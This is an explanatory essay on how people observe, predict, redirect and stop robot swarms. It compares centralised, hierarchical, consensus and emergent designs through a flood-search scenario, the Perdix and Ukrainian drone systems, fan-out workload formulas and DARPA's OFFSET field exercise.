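# Human control of centralised, decentralised and emergent robot swarms

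## Robot swarms and what it takes to control one

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate their actions towards a common goal. The robots may fly, drive or swim, and they may be all one model or a mixture of several. The operator, the person who directs or supervises the robots while they work, deals mostly with the group and only occasionally with a single robot. In a flooded town, for example, the operator marks the streets to search, and the robots (or a computer that plans for them) determine which robot searches which street. Engineers took the idea from bird flocks, fish schools and ant colonies, where animals that respond mainly to what is near them produce orderly large-scale movement.

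### What counts as a swarm

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) found no settled definition of a swarm, so in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), they proposed a working definition much like the one above. Experts disagreed on the minimum size, with some accepting two robots and others requiring at least forty. But they agreed that robots have to work together in some way to count as a swarm, however many there are.

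Forty drones flown by forty pilots are not a swarm, because any coordination happens between the pilots. Robots that merely act at the same time are not a swarm either. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, a research survey by Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), gives the example of several robots that each search a different area for victims and never adjust to one another. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the same test to the so-called swarm attacks on a Russian airbase and on Saudi oil fields, in which many drones flew at once but did not communicate or cooperate. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, suggests the name "proto-swarms" for such groups.

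Drone light shows are a borderline case of swarming. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, an external computer commanded all 1,218 of Intel's drones. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli doubt that this was "true" swarming, since drones that follow pre-programmed paths need not be aware of each other. Many roboticists use a stricter definition. Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2026), in *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms*, define a swarm as many robots working without a central unit of control, which excludes any group with a central planner, however well its members cooperate.

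The strict definition leaves out most of the large swarms that people actually fly. Vásárhelyi (2026), who has built both self-coordinating and centrally controlled swarms, writes in *Drone Swarms* that his team tested self-coordinating drones outdoors in groups of 50 to 100, while centrally controlled shows already run to several thousand. Verbruggen counts centrally planned groups as swarms because discussions of military policy usually do. A better reason to include them is that we can only tell which control problems come from lacking a central planner if we also look at groups that have one.

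### Why use many robots, and why not steer each by hand

The advantages that writers on swarms usually name are coverage, scale and replaceable members. Forty drones over a flooded town can watch forty streets at once, while a single drone sees only one. If three of the forty fail, the rest can spread out to cover the gap. The operator can also add robots for a larger town or send fewer to a village. These advantages are why Strobel and colleagues think swarms could suit large disasters. Vásárhelyi is more cautious about scale. He writes that when drones coordinate among themselves, adding more of them is one of the hardest problems in practice, because their interactions can turn chaotic.

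Steering each robot by hand loses most of this. Kolling and colleagues compare the operator's work to the running time of a computer program, which may or may not grow with the size of the problem. If every robot needs its own commands, the effort grows in proportion to the number of robots. If the robots also depend on one another, as when several push the same box, the effort grows faster, because each command changes what the other robots must do. But an operator who draws a search region on a map performs one action whether ten robots respond or a thousand, provided the robots can avoid collisions by themselves. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli call direct control of each unit "both impossible and counterproductive". They also cite an estimate that keeping one Predator, a remotely piloted military aircraft, in the air for 24 hours can take up to 168 people, a level of staffing that would make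 a swarm pointless if every robot needed it.

Someone still has to be in charge of the swarm as a whole. Kolling and colleagues give three reasons: a person can notice where the software falls short, may know things the robots cannot sense, and can tell the robots when the mission's goal has changed.

### Observing, predicting, changing and stopping

Human control here means a person's ability to make the swarm do what they intend. Verbruggen uses the term in nearly the same way, for the extent of human influence on a mission's outcome. It can be divided into four abilities. Suppose a fire service has sent forty drones to look for people stranded on roofs.

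The operator can observe the swarm if the screen shows which streets the drones have searched and which drones have dropped out. But software has already filtered, combined and scored whatever the operator sees, as Longo (2026) points out in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response. A district where rain stopped the heat cameras from detecting people might appear on the map in the same colour as a district with nobody in it.

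Before sending half the drones to the hospital, the operator needs to predict roughly how long the move will take and which streets it will leave uncovered. Kolling and colleagues say that the accuracy required depends on the situation, but that without some forecast an operator cannot connect a command with its effects.

Then a caller reports a family in an attic outside the search area, and the operator changes the swarm's course by redirecting several drones there. When a rescue helicopter approaches, the operator has to stop the search and clear the airspace. Stopping a flying robot means landing it or having it wait somewhere safe, so the operator needs a plan as well as a stop button.

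A person can have some of these abilities and lack others. In a light show with fixed flight paths, the operator knows where each drone should be at every second but may be able to do little to change the show except end it. The operator of another swarm might be able to send orders at any time but have only a vague idea of what each order will do. Longo draws on work by Sterz and colleagues, which holds that effective oversight requires power over the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and appropriate intentions. The operator gets knowledge from observing and predicting the swarm, and power from being able to change or stop it. Self-control and good intentions must come from the operator because no swarm design can provide them. A supervisor who lacks knowledge or power cannot oversee the swarm effectively but may well be blamed for what it does, which is a legal problem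 as much as an engineering one.

### Direct and supervisory control, before launch and after

Under direct control, a person steers a robot continuously, as with a toy car. Under supervisory control, the person sets goals and limits, watches, and steps in when necessary, while the machines handle their own movements. Verbruggen notes that supervision requires less intensive attention and leaves the operator more aware of the wider situation, so one person can manage several systems. But supervision also brings boredom, and an operator whose attention has drifted needs to work out what has gone wrong before taking over. There may not be time for that in an emergency.

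*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) tested two ways of controlling a flocking swarm through a helper robot, which drove the swarm from behind, roughly as a sheepdog drives sheep. People either steered the helper by hand or left more of the driving to software. Steering by hand required constant spatial reasoning and path planning, and the results varied significantly with how well the swarm held together. The more autonomous mode handled these differences better. Even when steering by hand, people directly controlled only one robot. Direct control of a swarm generally works in a similar way, with the operator driving one robot or a few and relying on the others to respond.

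Operators can switch between modes of control. Kolling and colleagues describe a study in which operators could let the swarm spread across open ground by itself or select groups of robots and send them to chosen points. The operators did best when they mixed the two. According to the survey, how well people would manage such switching under pressure was still largely unstudied.

People exercise much of their control before any robot takes off. Engineers write and test the rules that the robots follow. The fire service then sets the search boundary, the time limit, the lowest permitted height, and what a drone should do if it loses its radio link. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that once the swarm is in the air, it takes over directing its movements in detail, as a local commander would in a military hierarchy. Choices made before launch need no radio link, but they depend on foresight.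 A boundary drawn in the morning may be wrong by noon because the water has risen. Operators can respond to the new water level during the flight, but only while the link works and only with the commands that the designers provided.

An operator who picks from a menu of pre-programmed group behaviours is choosing among other people's plans. Verbruggen objects that such menus reflect what the designers intended, and she compares two existing missile systems. Commanders of the naval system Aegis write specific instructions for each mission, whereas operators of the ground-based Patriot choose between modes that others programmed beforehand. A person is in control before either system fires, but the Aegis commander has much more freedom to fit the system to the mission.

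Newer software may make the two periods less distinct. Strobel and colleagues propose that robots carry foundation models, large neural networks of the type behind chatbots, which could write new control programs during a mission. If the model writes a program before launch, people can inspect it. A program it writes during the mission could handle an event that nobody planned for, but no person would have checked the program first.

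### Two relations of autonomy

Kolling and colleagues place swarms at 7 or above on Sheridan's scale, the best-known scale of autonomy, which runs from 1, where the human controls everything, to 10, where the machine is fully autonomous. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) reports a scale made for swarms of unmanned vehicles, with four steps from manual operation to full autonomy.

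With a swarm, autonomy can vary in two relationships. Between the person and the group, it varies in how much the group may do without asking. Between each robot and the group, it varies in how much the robot decides for itself and how much it takes from a planner or a joint decision. Kolling and colleagues credit an earlier author with separating automation within the swarm from automation of the operator's decisions, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli similarly distinguish human-machine from machine-machine interaction.

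Two drone swarms searching the same flooded town can be controlled in different ways. In the first, an operator must approve every new search area, and the drones then divide the area among themselves. In the second, a computer on the ground chooses new areas without consulting anyone and plans a path that each drone must follow. Individual drones in the first swarm have wide discretion, though the group has little. Those in the second decide nothing, yet the group acts without human approval. It is hard to see which swarm should score higher on an autonomy scale from 1 to 10. Any score would also hide what an operator most needs to know. The first swarm's operator decides where it goes but may be unable to say which drone will fly down which street, while the second swarm's operator can read every path in advance but hasn't approved where the swarm goes.

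*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) takes a contrary view. It applies one set of levels to single spacecraft and to whole groups, and finds no need to change it for constellations, clusters or swarms. This is reasonable for its purpose, because the scale measures how much the spacecraft do compared with a human operator on the ground. It does not cover how the satellites relate to one another. The same work discusses an older scale by Clough for uncrewed aircraft, which has eleven levels and ranks groups of aircraft above single ones, as though each aircraft had to reach a certain autonomy before it could join a group. Drone light shows fit this ordering badly because, as Vásárhelyi explains, their drones can stay simple when a central planner makes the decisions.

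War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, an essay on military robots, replaces the single scale with three dimensions that it treats as independent: the command relationship between human and machine, the machine's complexity, and the type of decision the machine takes over. This is an improvement, but none of the three describes how machines in a group relate to one another, so describing a swarm requires at least one more.

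The two relations can affect each other even where designers set them separately. Giving the robots more autonomy reduces the operator's work, but it can leave the operator less sure of what is going on. Hussein and Abbass cite a finding that people prefer highly autonomous robot teammates but become less aware of what the team is doing as its autonomy increases.

### Does the difficulty lie in swarms or in their design?

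Some experts think that a swarm is unpredictable by nature and that appropriate human control over it is a contradiction. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report this view but do not share it. After reviewing the technical literature with military swarms in mind, however, Verbruggen argued in 2019 that not all problems apply to all swarms. She thought the most pressing ones concern decentralised swarms, which have no central planner, and especially emergent swarms, whose group behaviour arises from each robot reacting to its neighbours and surroundings.

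Vásárhelyi's experience seven years later supports this. He finds swarms without a central planner less transparent, less predictable and harder to certify. But he adds that a central planner is a potential single point of failure and depends on a reliable link, so centralised swarms may have control problems of their own. Some of the difficulties Verbruggen lists as common to swarms, including heavy mental workload, scarce bandwidth and delayed signals, could trouble anyone directing many machines at a distance. Verbruggen also lists the harm that badly timed commands can do, but Kolling and colleagues trace that problem largely to experiments with flocking swarms, which have no planner.

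We can test Verbruggen's thesis by examining what a person can observe, predict, change and stop in each design. If a difficulty also occurs in centrally planned swarms, the lack of a central planner cannot be its only cause. If it occurs only where group behaviour emerges from local reactions, she was right to look for its cause there.

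## Four ways to coordinate a swarm

Policy writers usually sort swarms into four types. The American defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (2014) that militaries with the right command structures for swarms would gain an advantage. His *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) listed four such structures, from most to least centralised. Verbruggen uses the same four and groups them into those with a central planner (centralised and hierarchical swarms) and those without one (consensus and emergent swarms).

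### The four types

In a centralised swarm, the robots report their positions, battery levels and findings to one planner, which works out a plan for the whole group and sends each robot its task or path. The robots don't need to exchange messages with one another. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare this to air traffic control, where pilots fly their own aircraft but all coordination goes through the control centre. According to *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (2025), the main advantage is performance, because a single decision-maker can weigh each robot's needs against the goal of the group. However, the planner has to keep running, stay within reach of every robot and have enough computing power to plan for all of them. It can give a failed robot's task to another robot, but if the planner itself fails, coordination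 ends unless another machine can take over.

A hierarchical swarm passes orders down through layers of leader robots. Squad leaders direct the individual robots and take orders from controllers higher up. A squad leader needs detailed information only about its own squad, so less data has to reach the top. Losing a follower matters little, but if a squad leader is lost, the whole squad gets no orders until another robot replaces the leader.

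Scharre and Verbruggen disagree about whether hierarchical coordination is centralised. Verbruggen says it is, since tasks still come from above. Scharre counts "localized squad commanders" as decentralised control, because they move decisions closer to the robots that carry them out. Verbruggen's grouping seems more useful for questions of human control, because the followers in a hierarchy do not choose their own tasks and some machine always holds a list of which robot is doing what.

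The robots in a consensus swarm agree on a choice or divide up tasks by exchanging votes, bids or estimates. In an auction, for instance, each robot calculates how much time and battery it would need to search a certain street and sends that figure to the others, and the robot with the lowest figure takes the street. Each robot works from its own data and whatever the others have sent. Scharre thinks this can work over links too weak to carry all the data a central planner would need. When a robot fails, the rest can auction its street again, provided they notice it has gone silent.

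In an emergent swarm, each robot reacts to its neighbours and surroundings, and the robots never make an explicit group decision. Scharre describes two ways they can coordinate indirectly, without sending messages. One is co-observation, where robots watch each other as birds in a flock do. The other is stigmergy, where one robot changes the environment and others respond to the change, as termites do when they build. An enemy cannot stop either by jamming radio. If a robot drops out, its neighbours react to the gap.

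Robots in an emergent swarm can still communicate by radio. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) allows group behaviour to emerge from explicit wireless messages as well as from stigmergy. A drone that broadcasts its position so that others can keep their distance is still part of an emergent swarm if the others only react. A consensus swarm has to produce a joint answer, such as a winning bid or an agreed direction. The boundary is sometimes blurry. Robots that keep adjusting their heading to the average of their neighbours' headings may all end up facing the same way, which could reasonably be classed as either consensus or emergent behaviour.

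### Is a centrally planned group a swarm?

Many roboticists prefer a stricter definition of a swarm, which would exclude the centralised and hierarchical types. *Swarm-Enabling Technology for Multi-Robot Systems* (2017) adopts Brambilla and colleagues' 2013 definition, under which the robots sense and communicate locally and have neither centralised control nor access to global information. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, set six conditions: there must be several robots, they must be alike, each must be able to sense and act for itself, they must influence one another, an observer must be able to recognise a group behaviour, and the group must be decentralised with no leader.

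Roboticists agree less than this suggests. Vega and Nowzari checked thirteen works on swarms against their six conditions and found that seven met the decentralisation condition and only four met all six. Some works failed the decentralisation condition because they let the robots know the group's goal and work towards it together, which is unrelated to having a central planner.

An example in the same paper shows how strict this rule is. Six objects move steadily around a circle. They might be bolted to a turntable or carried round separately by outside forces. They might be robots with a one-bit sensor that turn one way when they see another robot ahead and the other way when they don't. Or they might be robots that are given the goal of forming a circle and adjust their spacing to do so. An observer could see the same motion in each case, but Vega and Nowzari count only the robots with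 the one-bit sensor as a swarm. Their rule seems to exclude many consensus swarms too, since robots that bid for streets are given the job they are dividing up. The example also shows that operators cannot tell how a swarm coordinates just by watching it move.

*Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, takes the opposite view. It defines a swarm as at least three unmanned platforms that work under a unified command authority towards a shared objective. The definition allows any form of coordination from central control to distributed consensus, but the paper recommends central control for missions where failure would have very serious consequences.

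Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report an intermediate position, in which a central controller may belong to a swarm if it is one of the robots. If a human operator does the controller's job, the group is arguably no longer a swarm.

Part of this dispute comes from using "control" for two different things. The German definition requires someone to command the group, while the definition from Brambilla and colleagues excludes a machine that coordinates the robots centrally. Sixty robots that auction off streets among themselves while one operator sets their goals could satisfy both. The definitions differ on groups with a central planner, and this affects how we should read general claims about swarms. For example, the claim that swarms have no single point of failure is nearly true by definition if a swarm cannot have a central planner. Under the German definition, the claim is false of many swarms,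 and engineers have to check it for each one.

### Clearing a quarter of a flooded district

Suppose sixty flying robots are searching a flooded district and have spread out evenly over it. The operator learns of a gas leak in the north-east quarter, where a spark from a motor could cause an explosion. The fifteen or so robots there have to leave at once. Assume the radio works and the operator can mark a closed area on the map.

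In a centralised swarm, the order has to reach the planner. The planner finds a way out for each of the fifteen robots and probably reroutes many others, because their streets are about to get more crowded. Then it sends out the new instructions. If the screen shows the plan, the operator can see where each robot will go and roughly when the last one should be out. A robot that has lost contact with the planner will stay on its old route, but the planner can flag that the robot has not replied.

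The sixty robots could instead form six squads, each with one leader and nine followers. All six leaders need the order, even those whose squads are far from the leak, because otherwise they might send a robot into the closed area a minute later. Each leader plans for its own squad, and a higher controller may have to stop two squads from leaving by the same narrow street. The operator can expect to see which squads are moving and in which direction, but will see individual robots' routes only if the leaders report them. If one leader misses the order, up to ten robots may stay in the closed area together.

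In a consensus swarm, the order has to reach every robot, either directly or relayed by other robots. The closed streets drop out of the auction, and the fifteen robots bid for work elsewhere, which produces the new plan. The operator can expect the quarter to empty but can't say where each robot will end up until the bidding is over. A sensible designer would have each robot leave first and bid afterwards, so that the evacuation doesn't wait for the auction. Some robots may also miss the order and keep bidding for closed streets.

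The emergent version depends on what rules the robots already have. If each robot carries a map and a rule to stay out of closed areas, the operator can broadcast the boundary to all sixty, and the fifteen will head for the edge without anyone working out a new plan for the group. The operator can expect the quarter to thin out, but may find it hard to predict where the robots will gather and when the last one will leave, especially if robots that have just crossed the boundary block those behind them. If the robots have no such rule, the operator has to influence them through whatever they do react to. Scharre suggests simulated pheromones, digital versions of the scents that ants leave, which could repel the robots from a danger zone.

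It is not obvious which design would clear the quarter fastest. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich favour central planning because the planner can update the plan and send it out, whereas changing a decentralised swarm often means changing the local rules on every robot. Verbruggen notes that centralised swarms find good-enough solutions quickly but distribute commands slowly. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli expect less delay when an operator addresses the whole group at once, since no controller has to turn the order into separate instructions first. These views are compatible if the fastest design depends on whether the designers foresaw the order. If the robots already have a rule for closed areas, one broadcast could be faster than sending sixty new routes. If they don't, a central planner has a large advantage, because updating one machine is enough to redirect all the robots.

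In all the designs, nearly every robot inside the quarter has to receive a signal from the operator, a planner, a leader or another robot before it will leave. The exception is an emergent swarm whose robots follow departing neighbours, where the operator relies on those neighbours to set off. Robots can therefore miss an order with or without a central planner, but the design affects how many miss it together and whether anyone finds out.

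### What the four-way list runs together

In the gas leak, it mattered who received the order, who worked out the new plan, and what information they used. Each category in the four-way list combines answers to all three questions. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consider separately what the operator orders, how the order spreads through the swarm, and how the robots then work together.

| Layer | What it settles | Options in Ekelhof and Persi Paoli |
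|---|---|---|
| Command | What the operator orders | Simple instructions such as "search this area"; higher-level intent; a choice among stored behaviours; approval of plans that the robots propose; limits on time and space |
| Control architecture | Who receives the order and how tasks are shared out | Centralised: one controller; hierarchical: several squad leaders; ensemble-level: the whole group at once; behavioural: robots that each hold a library of behaviours |
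| Coordination | How the robots carry out their tasks together | Following a leader; consensus; utility functions, which score actions by cost and reward; emergence |

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli think that, in theory, any method of coordination could go with any control architecture. An operator might send the closed area to a single robot, which announces it to the rest, and they all bid for new streets. The order then goes through a central robot, but the robots coordinate by consensus. Or the operator might broadcast to all sixty robots, which then follow a few leaders out of the quarter. One swarm can also use different methods for different jobs. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of robots that share data by consensus but follow a leader when choosing a route.

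Scharre allows for such mixtures. He describes software for real-time strategy games in which one layer of agents handled tactics within squads, another moved the squads, and a third planned the whole game. Each layer could in principle use a different type of coordination. For example, squads might move by emergence while central software assigns their tasks and a person decides on strategy. The label "emergent" may therefore apply to only some of a swarm's decisions, and we should ask which ones.

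The categories in the three-layer scheme also overlap. Ensemble-level control is defined by who receives the order, and behavioural control by what the robots have stored. A swarm could easily be under both, for example if an operator broadcasts "patrol" to robots that all have a patrol program. The scheme also lists choosing a stored behaviour as both a type of command and an architecture. It uses "leader" both for a robot that flies ahead while the others keep formation behind it and for one that assigns tasks to the others, which makes it a planner. An operator could get the whole task list from a planner, but a robot that only flies in front may not have one.

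The four types, as defined above, are still useful names for how robots divide up their work. But we can't tell from a swarm's type which robots receive the operator's commands, what information the robots have or which decisions a person still makes.

### Elected planners and robots that swerve

If the planner in a centralised swarm is one of the robots, designers can make the swarm less fragile by having another robot take over when the planner fails. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli mention two possible rules, which give the job either to the robot with the lowest tail number or to the one flying highest. Only robots with the necessary software and computing power can be candidates. The robots could instead vote, using consensus to pick a planner. The swarm would still be centralised for most of the mission, because one machine assigns all the tasks at any given moment. When the planner can change,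 the operator in the gas leak needs the order to reach whichever robot has the job at the time. If buildings cut the group in two, each half might appoint its own planner, and both would need the order.

A swarm is harder to classify when a central planner gives each robot a route but the robots avoid obstacles and each other by themselves. This design fits two of Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich's categories. They list local autonomy within broad commands as one way to make a centralised swarm more robust, but they also define a hybrid as a swarm with central coordination of the mission and local autonomy for low-level behaviour. The category matters because they rate predictability as high for centralised swarms and medium for hybrids.

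It seems reasonable to call such a swarm centralised as long as swerving cannot change which robot has which task. Even then, not every movement is predictable. If fifteen robots leave the closed quarter by the same street, each one's swerve may force the next to swerve, causing a jam that isn't in the plan. A little emergence can therefore occur under a central planner, and an operator who sees only the planned routes may not expect it.

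### The Perdix drones and their box

In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake in California. Will Roper, who headed the Strategic Capabilities Office at the time, the Pentagon unit responsible for the test, later recalled in Air and Space Forces Magazine's *The Looming Swarm* (2019) that he had struggled to find a test range. The people he approached wanted a flight plan for each drone. Roper had none, so he offered to draw a box that the drones would stay inside.

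The box in this story only limits where the drones may go. A swarm with a central planner could stay inside it equally well, so the swarm need not be emergent, even though the story makes it sound that way. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli rightly treat the box as a kind of command.

We have to rely on the Strategic Capabilities Office's own description of how the drones coordinated. Its *Perdix Fact Sheet* states that they have a "distributed brain" and no leader, and that every drone communicates with every other. The US Department of Defense (2017) announced that the test had demonstrated collective decision-making, and quoted Roper comparing the drones to swarms in nature. If we accept this, Perdix was decentralised. Collective decision-making suggests consensus, while the comparison with nature suggests emergence, but we cannot tell which Perdix used because none of these accounts gives the algorithm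 or describes what the messages contained.

The claim that every drone communicated with every other also fits poorly with the usual picture of a decentralised swarm. Verbruggen contrasts decentralised swarms, which decide on local information, with swarms that gather information at the level of the whole group. If all 103 drones, which form more than 5,000 pairs, really shared their data, each could have had the same picture of the group and calculated the same plan from it. Such a swarm would have no leader but would still use information about the whole group.

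The fact sheet also compares the operators to a sports coach calling "plays", which are pre-programmed group behaviours such as watching over a field. The office argues that operators can predict what the swarm will do because the drones cannot change their plays. This is true of the general behaviour, since an operator who calls for surveillance of a field can expect to get it, but according to the fact sheet the drones decide how best to run the play. With the box and the play, an operator would have had a fairly good idea of where the swarm would be and what it would be doing, but much less idea of where each drone would be.

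### Two systems in use in Ukraine

Reports from the war in Ukraine describe working systems, mostly in terms of what the operator does. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) covers a system that already carries cargo at the front. Its drones launch in turn and navigate to the destination without GPS. The operator marks an area on the map, and the system calculates collision-free routes for the whole group. The operator sees all the drones in a single interface, can switch between them with one click, and flies by hand only in the last minutes of the mission.

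This is probably a centralised swarm, because one calculation covers every drone's route. The ministry does not say whether the drones adjust to one another in flight. If they only follow their assigned routes, the system is close to a drone light show and would not count as a swarm under the stricter definitions. Control also changes during the flight, because a planner coordinates the group for most of the way and a person then steers single drones at the end.

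Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer is much harder to classify. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the drones decide the order of attack themselves and adapt when, for example, a battery runs low. According to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces*, units typically use the software with three drones and have reportedly used it with eight, while the company has tested it with up to 25. An officer quoted in To Vima's *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* described a common mission with one reconnaissance drone and two that carry small bombs. The operator sets a target zone and, once a position has been spotted, gives the command to engage. The reconnaissance drone maps the route for the other two, and the drones decide which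 of them will release a bomb and when.

Parts of this account suggest different kinds of coordination. A reconnaissance drone that maps the route for the others sounds like a leader, while drones that settle the timing among themselves sound like a consensus swarm. Defense One (2025) describes a swarm that shares and analyses data as a group, which could mean that equals exchange data or that one computer processes a common pool of it. Fink and Westlake (2026), writing in *NATO Drones* as developers of such systems, say that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. In the Ukrainian operation they sketch, software helps determine which drone is best placed to continue, based on its location, payload and chances of survival. Both a central planner and a drone calculating its bid in an auction would use this information.

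None of these reports gives the location of the computer that makes the choice. It might be on the ground, on the reconnaissance drone or on all three drones at once, so it is not yet clear which of the four types Swarmer's system belongs to. It would help to know what the two armed drones do if the reconnaissance drone is shot down. If they can no longer divide the work between them, the reconnaissance drone was probably their planner. If they still can, the planner may be on the ground, or there may be no single planner.

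## How many robots one person can supervise

Workload is the demand that a task makes on a person's mind, senses and body. An overloaded operator has more to do than they can keep up with, while an underloaded operator has so little to do that their attention drifts. Both problems can occur whether a central planner, an auction or local reactions coordinate the robots, because operators have limited attention and robots in any swarm break down, get stuck and find things that need a human decision.

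### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Suppose a search drone can work alone for 90 seconds before it needs 10 seconds of the operator's help. In those 90 seconds the operator can help nine other drones, so one person can handle ten. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* introduced the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate at once.

The 90 seconds are the drone's neglect time, which is how long the operator can ignore it before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The 10 seconds are the interaction time, which includes understanding the problem and deciding what to do as well as giving the command. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, give the formula:

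fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Robots that can do more by themselves have longer neglect times, and a better interface shortens each interaction with a robot. In an urban search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that could not.

Designers still use fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, to choose fleet sizes. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality control table for drone fleets, found that people took about 51 seconds to replan a route and about 38 to fly a drone by hand. Each drone needed attention every 263 seconds on average. Half of these interactions were take-offs, which took only five seconds, so the figures imply a fan-out of around ten.

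The number of robots one person can supervise depends on the robots and the task. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood found diminishing returns after about eight robots in a simulated search, but other tasks showed no such plateau.

### What waiting does to the number

In practice two drones may need help at the same moment, and one of them has to wait. The operator may also fail to notice that a drone needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time to the formula:

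fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 20 seconds for the operator, the fan-out falls from ten to four (90 ÷ (10 + 20) + 1). Cummings and Mitchell intend even this corrected figure as an upper limit.

They tested the correction on twelve people, who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Each person had one of four scheduling aids. The simplest was a table of times, and the most automated armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds because the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed the problem. Counting these waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36 per cent with the most automated aid and by up to 67 per cent with the others. Another aid pointed out upcoming busy periods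 and suggested ways to avoid them, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each aid, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The uncorrected formula also leaves the operator no spare time. With ten drones that each need 10 seconds in every 100, the operator is always busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. That would make seven drones a more sensible number than ten, even if none ever had to wait. Simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also suggest that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

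An operator whose average workload is low can still be overwhelmed if many requests arrive close together. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person supervising ten learning robots (which are not a swarm) would be busy for 9 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the robots' task. It adds that these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long a robot might wait.

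### One command for many robots

The fan-out formula fits robots that work independently and get help one at a time. When robots depend on one another, the operator's work can grow much faster than the swarm. If the operator has to settle conflicts between pairs of robots, for example, doubling the swarm from ten to twenty can more than quadruple the work, because the number of pairs rises from 45 to 190.

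Commanding robots as a group avoids much of this. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes the gain as spreading one interaction over many robots. If the operator in the example gives a 10-second command to a group of twenty drones, the operator spends half a second per drone. If each group then needs nothing for 90 seconds, the operator could run ten such groups, or 200 drones.

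Even when an operator can command the whole group at once, some problems, such as a flat battery or a jammed camera, must be handled one robot at a time. If each drone needs one minute of individual attention per hour, sixty drones would fill the operator's whole hour, even if commanding the group took no time. This work grows in proportion to the number of robots in every type of swarm, unless the robots or other people deal with the faults.

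Operators commonly command a group of robots through plays, like those of the Perdix drones. Taranta and colleagues built a system in which the operator sketches plays on a map. In one exercise, nine plays and fourteen marks on the map were enough to send out every available robot. This only works if the robots can navigate on their own. Taranta and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators could supervise no more than a few aircraft that lacked path planning and obstacle avoidance.

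### The OFFSET field exercise

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up the OFFSET programme (short for OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) to develop large swarms for use in towns. Two teams took the swarms they had built to a final exercise in November 2021, held in the army's mock town of about 45 buildings at Fort Campbell, Tennessee. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studies the workload of one team's commanders and concludes that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

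The team used one model of wheeled robot and four models of small drone, costing about $750 to $3,900 each. It added simulated robots, which the commander could direct in the same way. Eight shifts in the mock town yielded workload data, and the plans for those shifts listed 27 to 140 real robots and up to 125 simulated ones. Four more shifts took place in a hotel conference room because of rain, and these used only simulated robots.

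The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and worked with a three-dimensional model of the town, without seeing the robots directly. The plays, which the team called tactics, included watching a building or an area, forming a cordon, flocking, following another robot and exploring indoors. There were also simple orders to go somewhere, stop, return to the launch area or nudge a blocked robot out of its position. Before each mission, the team combined plays into a plan with several phases, and the commander signalled the start of each phase.

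A central program, the dispatcher, turned plays into instructions for the robots. It usually chose nearby robots with the right equipment, though the commander could name particular ones. The swarm was mostly centralised, but the robots had some autonomy because they planned their own routes.

To estimate workload, Adams and colleagues recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture with a chest strap, speech with a microphone, and room noise with a meter. Neural networks trained on an earlier supervision task turned these recordings into scores for mental, physical, speech and hearing workload. The headset had no eye tracker, so the visual score came from a model of the earlier task. The algorithm combined the scores into an overall estimate every five seconds and counted 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload. Roughly every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked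 the commander to rate their own workload, stress and fatigue.

Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) reached the overload threshold, equivalent to about half an hour in seventeen hours of recordings. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, and underload in none.

The longest period of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. The radio network kept failing that day, and the commander was trying to issue plays that the system did not carry out. On the previous day, the team had tried to keep as many robots moving as possible for visiting officials, and 16 per cent of the estimates from the first 35 minutes indicated overload. Later in that shift, the commander was overloaded for 3 minutes and 35 seconds while working out how many robots were still active and which drones needed new batteries.

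Only two people served as commander. Both had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. Other team members swapped batteries, watched for danger in the field and set up the dispatcher. One colleague told the commander which plans and plays to run, and the experimenter passed on radio messages. In the last shift, the two commanders directed the swarm together.

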